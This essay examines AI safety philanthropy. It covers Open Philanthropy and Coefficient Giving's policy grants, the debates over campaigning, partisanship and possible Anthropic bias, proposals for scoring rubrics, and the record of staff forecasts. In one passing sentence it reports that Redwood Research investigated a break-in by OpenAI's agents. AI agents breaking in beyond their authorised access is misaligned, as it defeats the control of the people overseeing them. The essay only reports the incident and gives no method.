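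The model compares policy with technical research, but leaves open whether policy money should go to researchers or campaigners. On that question, Dickens relied on a judgement, held with 70% confidence, that moving from no regulation to mediocre regulation helps more than moving from mediocre to good. Katja Grace goes further in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), arguing that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little, and that badly designed rules will mostly just slow AI down. If so, a campaign only needs to push in roughly the right direction, and careful research on policy details loses much of its value. In 2020, Muehlhauser worried that the direction itself might be wrong. People who would fund a mass campaign and those who would wait disagree more about this than about how politics works.

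Vael Gates, who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that there is probably little time left to slow AI down, and that grassroots and communications work is arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety. Gates also thinks that groups that are always short of money become timid, and that they need funding within weeks rather than months. Most of the evidence about individual groups comes from the groups themselves. PauseAI US, for example, has more than 15 local groups and has held over 100 meetings with policymakers, but these figures don't show whether it has changed anyone's mind.

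Shorter timelines strengthen this case, because research that would take five years to influence a law is worth little if the important decisions are made in two. But a campaign also needs time to build up, as Gates acknowledges, and funders who hurry are more likely to give money to people nobody has checked.

### The charge that the funder favours Anthropic

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a blunter explanation for its lack of Open Philanthropy money. She wrote on the EA Forum that Open Philanthropy had given her the runaround because "they want Anthropic to win". She offered no evidence there about its motives, but Open Philanthropy has had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and now works at the company, and Muehlhauser used to sit on its board.

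The donors' holdings are harder to establish. EA Forum readers who discussed the Center's closure assumed that Moskovitz owned part of Anthropic, but could not say how much. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety, have much of their wealth in AI. Coefficient Giving will give any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity so that its AI policy work stays credibly independent, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The commitment does not cover shares that its donors bought for themselves.

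However, money alone is a poor explanation. If Chen is right, Tallinn has a similar interest in the success of AI companies, yet he gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported PauseAI US.

Muehlhauser's November 2024 statement also counts against the charge. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that several grantees regularly criticised them, though less often than he would like. Some grantees also pushed for policies that nearly all of these companies opposed. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, recently investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Scrutiny of OpenAI is weak evidence about Anthropic, though, because the two compete.

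The Center's former employee suggests a less sinister explanation, which is that some influential people in the field trust AI companies to behave responsibly and so think it is too early to lobby for rules the companies dislike. This fits the known facts better than a plan to help Anthropic win. Such trust would still tilt grants away from groups like Elmore's, and disclosing shareholdings would not reveal it.

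### Whether partisan support hurts the cause

Almost all the American policy work that Open Philanthropy funded in 2024 was nonpartisan or bipartisan, according to Muehlhauser. Most people in the field lean left, so he considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent. Berger and Oehlsen made bipartisan support part of the 2025 strategy. A mass campaign puts that support at risk, because the people most willing to march against AI companies may mostly come from one side.

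garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks the fear is misplaced. When a cause is popular, the argument goes, a politician who takes it up looks better and the cause looks no worse. President Trump backed down over tariffs under heavy partisan attack because the policy was unpopular, and Republican attacks on President Biden's border policy did not make him want a looser one. Trump may be the only person who can stop the development of the most advanced AI, and garrison expects him to act only if the issue becomes far more prominent. That requires people with large audiences, many of whom are partisan. garrison would fund groups on the right for the same reason.

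In *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026), who managed Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, urges AI safety groups to learn from the populist left and treat regulation as a fight against corporate power. themayadecline argues that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will be an ally once serious limits on their power are at stake.

AI regulation does seem to be popular. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) points to large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia who think AI is advancing dangerously fast. But he adds that most of them don't yet consider it extremely important, and garrison's argument depends on an issue being prominent as well as popular. Its examples also mostly concern presidents under pressure over their own policies. Passing a law is different, because members of Congress can gain by denying the other party a victory. Large majorities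 have supported background checks for gun buyers for years, and Congress still splits over them largely by party.

So garrison has a good argument for pressing a president to act and a weaker one for a campaign to pass a bill. Either way, the funder can no longer keep AI out of electoral politics by staying out itself. The pro-industry group Leading the Future entered the 2026 midterm campaign with more than $100 million, and by October groups favouring AI safety had also become a major source of money, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

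### The complaint that it already funds too much

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became an adviser to Trump, believes donors have manufactured public distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reports that he blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by billionaires from effective altruism, including Moskovitz. He relies on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or even a moratorium on it. She traces much of their money to a few donors, who have together spent more than $1 billion studying or reducing the risk that AI poses to human survival.

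Weiss-Blatt has a point about concentrated funding. When one funder supports the researchers who describe a danger, the think tanks that propose remedies and the journalists who report on both, the public may see more independent agreement than there is. Muehlhauser replies that grantees often disagree with Open Philanthropy and with each other, and that some have advocated nearly opposite policies. Tracing the money shows who paid these groups, but it doesn't show that people would trust AI if the groups had not been funded. Critics of Open Philanthropy who want more protests can't show how much a protest changes, either.

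Some of the larger spending figures should be treated with caution. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that Coefficient Giving is at the centre of a network that has spent $5.9 billion, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. That is almost four times the total in Coefficient Giving's own figures for AI safety from 2024 to 2026, which include a projection for this year. The rest would have to come from other donors, earlier years or other causes.

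The Trump administration has accused effective altruism of promoting AI "doom", which critics call a distraction from growing public concern, as Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. This weakens the case for avoiding partisan grants, since a funder that avoids them will still have partisan enemies. But it also complicates the case for Coefficient Giving to pay for protests. garrison thinks most groups can safely take money from a donor who also funds the other side, with a possible exception for donors as famous for their politics as George Soros or Charles Koch. Moskovitz's opponents are trying to make him famous in that way. If they succeed, taking his money could hurt a grassroots group's credibility more than the money helps, and the group would do better to raise it elsewhere.

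## The dispute over how grants are judged and explained

In June 2025 Green-Lowe ended a long series of EA Forum posts by attacking how AI safety funders choose grants. He argued that AI policy gives them almost no feedback, so they can't learn by trial and error. Hardly any of their staff learned grantmaking outside effective altruism, and the funders don't use a scoring rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. He concluded that nothing stops them from funding whatever appeals to them personally, which he thinks is research. These funders had refused the money that would have kept the Center for AI Policy open, which gave him an obvious grievance but doesn't make his argument wrong.

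### Learning without feedback

A malaria funder can see which of its grants did best and copy the methods of whoever chose them. Green-Lowe thinks AI policy funders can't do this because the outcome is mostly all or nothing. Either a catastrophe happens or it doesn't, and the funder may find out only when it's too late to choose differently. Early signs of success are poor guides, since researchers can cite a policy paper hundreds of times without anyone in government acting on it.

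Coefficient Giving thinks it has learned a good deal from its grants. According to Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff have spent over a decade watching what their grants did or didn't achieve, and they see private information about grantees that outsiders don't. It is plausible that they have learned from this. A grantmaker will notice when a think tank misses its deadlines, or when officials start asking for its advice. But this is better evidence of who is competent than of which policies make a catastrophe less likely. Outsiders also have to take the claim on trust, because many of the most impressive successes were too sensitive to describe, according to a grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in 2026.

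When a reader challenged him, Green-Lowe softened his claim. He said funders could assess policy grants, but only by making a deliberate effort to track things like meetings with politicians, favourable press coverage and edits to bills, weighted by importance. This concession weakens his premise, but it supports his proposal for a rubric, since a rubric needs things that funders can count.

### The staff census

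To find out who makes grant decisions, Green-Lowe read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. He found six people on the AI safety side who had worked in philanthropy outside effective altruism. One had been a chief development officer for a decade, which is mostly a fundraising job. Three had run or staffed programmes at ordinary nonprofits, and two had briefly held jobs unrelated to grants. As far as he could tell, none had chosen grants for a traditional foundation.

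Green-Lowe sent the funders a draft and invited corrections, but the result of his tally depends on whom he counted as an AI grantmaker. He left out Carl Robichaud, a Longview employee who had spent a decade running nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation, though elsewhere in the post he says Longview's AI team should consult him. Nuclear policy is about as close to AI policy as traditional philanthropy gets, so the team at least had a colleague with relevant experience.

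The census fits Muehlhauser's account of hiring, in which generalist grantmakers often come straight from university. Four people his team hired that way directed a great deal of money within 18 months, which shows how quickly new staff get responsibility but not whether they chose good grants.

Green-Lowe wants the large funders to hire at least ten grantmakers from mainstream foundations and at least ten experienced political advocates. The advocates seem more useful, because someone who has lobbied Congress for years can judge a group's lobbying record. Grantmakers from mainstream foundations will know how to run a fair grant competition, but probably not which AI law is worth having or who could get it passed.

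### What a scoring rubric would change

Before he worked on AI, Green-Lowe spent five years at HomeBase, which ran competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance and 2 for raising their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever could not be counted, HomeBase averaged their marks, and everyone could see the final scores. He wants AI safety funders to adopt a similar system, in which they publish weighted criteria, tie some of them to countable results, and show applicants their scores. Grantmakers could still overrule the total if they wrote down why.

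The method suits homelessness better than AI policy, because apartments are what a homelessness funder wants. If Green-Lowe's own first premise is right and nobody can tell which policy grants worked, then nobody can tell which criteria predict success either, and the points will be based on guesses.

Even guesses are worth writing down, though, because other people can then dispute them. Suppose a research group scores 9 out of 10 for analysis and 4 for political access, while a lobbying group scores 5 and 9. If analysis counts for 70% of the total, the research group wins by 7.5 to 6.2. If political access counts for 70%, the lobbying group wins by 7.8 to 5.5. That one choice could decide the whole dispute between researchers and advocates, and a funder with an informal process can make it without anybody noticing. Ability Central, a funder of disability projects, published the points it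 gives applicants. Otherwise, Green-Lowe could not have criticised it for giving five times as many points for disabled people in leadership as for showing that a project is needed.

Green-Lowe is less convincing about how little structure the funders have now. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund anywhere has formal criteria, which is false. But that fund does score applications from −5 to +5, and it funds those whose average clears a threshold, most recently 2.9. Green-Lowe complains that the fund doesn't specify what the score should depend on. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria, and he could connect at most three of them to its refusal to fund the Center.

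He concludes from such letters that no procedure makes grantmakers connect their decisions to their principles. But a refusal letter is poor evidence of what happened internally. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy staff who recommend a grant write up the case for it, along with their reservations and uncertainties. A rejected applicant may never have had such a write-up, since staff produce them for the grants they recommend.

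Some grantmakers think published targets would do harm. One of them raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. If groups are scored on how many meetings they have with Congress, they can book hundreds of pointless ones with junior staff. Green-Lowe would also score the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until cheating is more trouble than doing the work. He points out that restaurants know what is on the hygiene inspector's checklist, and that the easiest way for them to pass is to clean the kitchen.

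But inspectors know that clean kitchens prevent food poisoning. Nobody knows how many meetings it takes to change a law, so a rubric could lead even an honest group towards the wrong work. Rewarding edits to bills, for example, would have discouraged the Center from building relationships for a later crisis. Vague expectations also cause problems. Green-Lowe says that if he had known in 2023 what donors expected for $2 million, he might have turned the job down or changed the plan.

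Open Philanthropy chose to rely on personal judgement long before this dispute. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that its process deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers. A month later, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that its grant decisions relied crucially on "uncertain, subjective judgments". A rubric tends to favour applicants with no serious weakness over those with one extraordinary strength, which is a problem for a funder looking for hits. Green-Lowe's override addresses most of this problem by letting grantmakers fund a low-scoring project they believe in, as long as they explain the exception.

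A rubric would also apply to less of the work than it once did, because Coefficient Giving now puts more effort into finding founders for its own project ideas, where there are no applications to rank. A score also wouldn't explain every refusal. Muehlhauser says a good group may go without money because it wants other donors, had a grant recently, or is waiting for someone to read its request.

Green-Lowe estimates that Open Philanthropy could spend at least $600,000 a year on rubrics, about half a percent of what it gives for AI governance. But staff time is scarcer than money. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, or roughly $600,000 a week, so each week a grantmaker spends explaining refusals delays about as much money as Green-Lowe's whole rubric budget. That is a fair reason not to write a long letter to every applicant, but it doesn't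 justify failing to write one rubric, which would serve all of them and might persuade those with no chance of funding not to apply.

### Micro-dooms

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects by how many "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million chances of catastrophe, they avert. Funders could then measure the value of a lobbying group, a research paper and a publicity campaign in the same unit.

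A hypothetical $2 million grant that staff expect to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| True reduction in risk | Micro-dooms averted | Cost per micro-doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 1,000 | $2,000 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 100 | $20,000 |
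| 0.001 percentage points | 10 | $200,000 |

If the next-best grant costs $50,000 per micro-doom averted, this one is either a bargain or a waste, and the staff cannot tell which from anything they can observe. The problem is worse if the grant might also increase the risk. If it has a 60% chance of averting 100 micro-dooms and a 40% chance of adding 100, it averts 20 in expectation, at $100,000 each.

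The manager who suggested the unit has since decided that estimating correctly is so hard that grantmakers mostly have to make qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe replies that a rough number with honest error bars is still better than no number, and that funders should at least get the order of magnitude right. Rough numbers can help when two estimates share the same error. If staff overrate all lobbying tenfold, they will still rank two lobbying groups correctly. But Green-Lowe wants to compare lobbying with research, and the errors in those estimates are likely to differ.

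He adds that if grantmakers can't estimate even the order of magnitude of a grant's impact, they know too little to pick individual grants. In that case, he thinks they should fund every plausible project in the best category, which he takes to be advocacy. I don't think this follows, because ignorance about each advocacy grant is also a reason to doubt that advocacy is the best category.

### Why rare hits are hard to count

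A funder that waits to see how many of its grants succeed, instead of relying on estimates, needs a great many grants when successes are rare. Suppose each grant has a 5% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Twenty grants will then produce no successes 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20), and 60 grants will produce none about 5% of the time. On the same assumptions, the 37 AI governance grants that Muehlhauser listed in 2020 would have had a 15% chance of producing none.

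It is even harder to tell a good funder from a mediocre one. If each of the mediocre funder's grants has a 2% chance of success, 20 grants in a row will fail 67% of the time. That is less than twice as often as for the good funder, so 20 straight failures are very weak evidence that a funder is mediocre. Real policy grants also aren't independent, since one election can make a dozen of them fail at once.

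Someone also has to decide what counts as a hit and who gets credit for it. If five groups with different donors work on a law and it passes, each donor can claim the success, so one hit may be counted five times across the field.

In 2016, Wildeford tried to get around this by offering $1,500 for a study of other funders' records. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed adding up the greatest successes of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000 and dividing by everything they had spent. By March 2017, a volunteer had taken on the project, with a more careful plan to compare 40 grants from foreign aid funders that took big risks and ones that wanted strong evidence. Judges would rank the grants without knowing who had paid for them. Wildeford raised the fee to $2,000 for an estimated 70 hours of work.

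The project failed for lack of data. Most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did usually had none from before 2000. So nobody found out whether hits-based giving had done better or worse than the alternative. Coefficient Giving would not have this problem with its own grants, which it has tracked from the start.

### What the funder measures

Open Philanthropy began experimenting with numerical forecasts in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to the write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year, and later mark them true or false. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions. Of the 1,345 that had come due, they had marked 743 as true or false.

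Prieto measured the accuracy of these 743 forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217, while someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on different questions.

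The staff were fairly well calibrated, which means that events they thought 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. They were overconfident about events they called more than 90% likely, which happened only a little over half the time, but there were just eight of those. They did worse on resolution, the ability to tell what will happen from what won't, scoring 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. According to Prieto, Muehlhauser guesses this is because resolution takes research into each question, while staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. In a quarter of the organisation's focus areas, the forecasts were no better than saying 50% every time.

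That is a modest result for a funder that relies on judgement, and it may overstate how well staff forecast. Forecasts were optional, and the person who made one usually also decided whether it had come true. According to a reply in the EA Forum discussion of the review, only about 2% of the forecasts predicted something bad, so they are almost no evidence of whether staff can foresee harm, which was Muehlhauser's great worry about AI policy.

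A bigger limitation is the choice of questions to forecast. One published example gives an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant, and another gives a 75% chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. Both predictions could come true for a project that made no difference, if the funder and its advisers still thought well of it. About half the forecasts covered two years or less, and forecasts attached to grants can't show what rejected applicants would have done with funding.

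Still, few funders publish anything of the kind. GiveWell, whose grants are much easier to measure, only later gathered its forecasts into a database. Of the 660 forecasts it had made from 2021 to 2023, 198 had results.

There seems to be no similar public review of the AI policy grants. The nearest thing is the list of successes in the March 2026 letter, where Berger admits he struggled for years to state the track record crisply. Coefficient Giving credits its grants with saving over 100,000 lives through global health work and improving the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. It gives no such number for AI, but says it jumpstarted the field and supported people who went on to do important work. Its best example is MATS, a training programme that had five fellows and no full-time staff in its first cohort, after a $250,000 grant in 2019. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time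 and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. This looks like a real hit in training researchers, but the letter gives no comparable example of a law or a campaign. One commenter on Muehlhauser's 2026 post asked for a public account of what went wrong with an early grant to OpenAI, which would be at least as instructive as another success story.

### What Good Ventures would not fund, and who knew

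The restriction on right-of-centre grants, which Good Ventures loosened in 2025, also caused an argument about candour. In November 2024 Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy projects to "several funders". He didn't say whether these included Good Ventures, by far the largest, until a reader asked. He then confirmed that Good Ventures had ruled out some of this work. The reader had asked because someone who knows that the main funder won't pay for a project might take a well-paid job and donate to it instead.

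Habryka believed that most people had read the original post to mean that Good Ventures had no real objection to such grants, and he called this substantially harmful. He also wanted people to stop saying that Open Philanthropy "is funding" a project, because Open Philanthropy recommends grants and the donors decide. He argued that recommending a grant used to be effectively the same as funding it, but no longer was. Muehlhauser agreed about the wording and said his team was already changing it. He added that he had meant to correct some misconceptions, not to describe everything that had changed.

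They also disagreed about how much of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures. Habryka said it was 95% or more. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, and Habryka offered to bet that it was above 90%, though he admitted knowing less about AI governance. The growth figures in the March 2026 letter imply that Good Ventures supplied roughly 85% of the total in 2024, but this doesn't settle the bet, because Habryka left out grants that other donors would have made anyway.

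Habryka was right that Muehlhauser's post was unclear. Nothing in it was false, but it omitted a fact that anyone deciding whether to start a conservative policy group needed. They got that fact only because well-informed readers pressed for it.

### Explaining individual grants

Coefficient Giving now provides some of the explanation that Karnofsky promised in his 2016 essay, but mainly for whole programmes. It gives reasons and admits doubts in its AI strategy, and it described what staff would look for in its call for proposals.

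Coefficient Giving rarely explains individual grants in detail, having stopped writing up each one that way in 2016. It thinks full explanation suits GiveWell, which asks the public to follow its recommendations, but not an organisation whose main job is to give money away well. Open Philanthropy's notice of a $75,000 prize for the Forecasting Research Institute names the work that earned the prize and the programme that paid for it, but gives no argument for or against the award. A prize that small hardly needs one, but a reader who wants to know why a policy group got several million dollars will often find little more.

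Muehlhauser has remarked that most outsiders guess wrongly about refusals. This can also be used to criticise Open Philanthropy, because if people who follow it closely keep guessing wrong, it hasn't given them enough information.

A funder has good reasons to keep a grantee's plans private while a bill is before Congress. Those reasons are weaker once the bill has passed or failed, and the funder could then publish what it had expected and what happened. They don't apply to a combined accuracy score for the AI policy forecasts, because it wouldn't reveal any grantee's plans.
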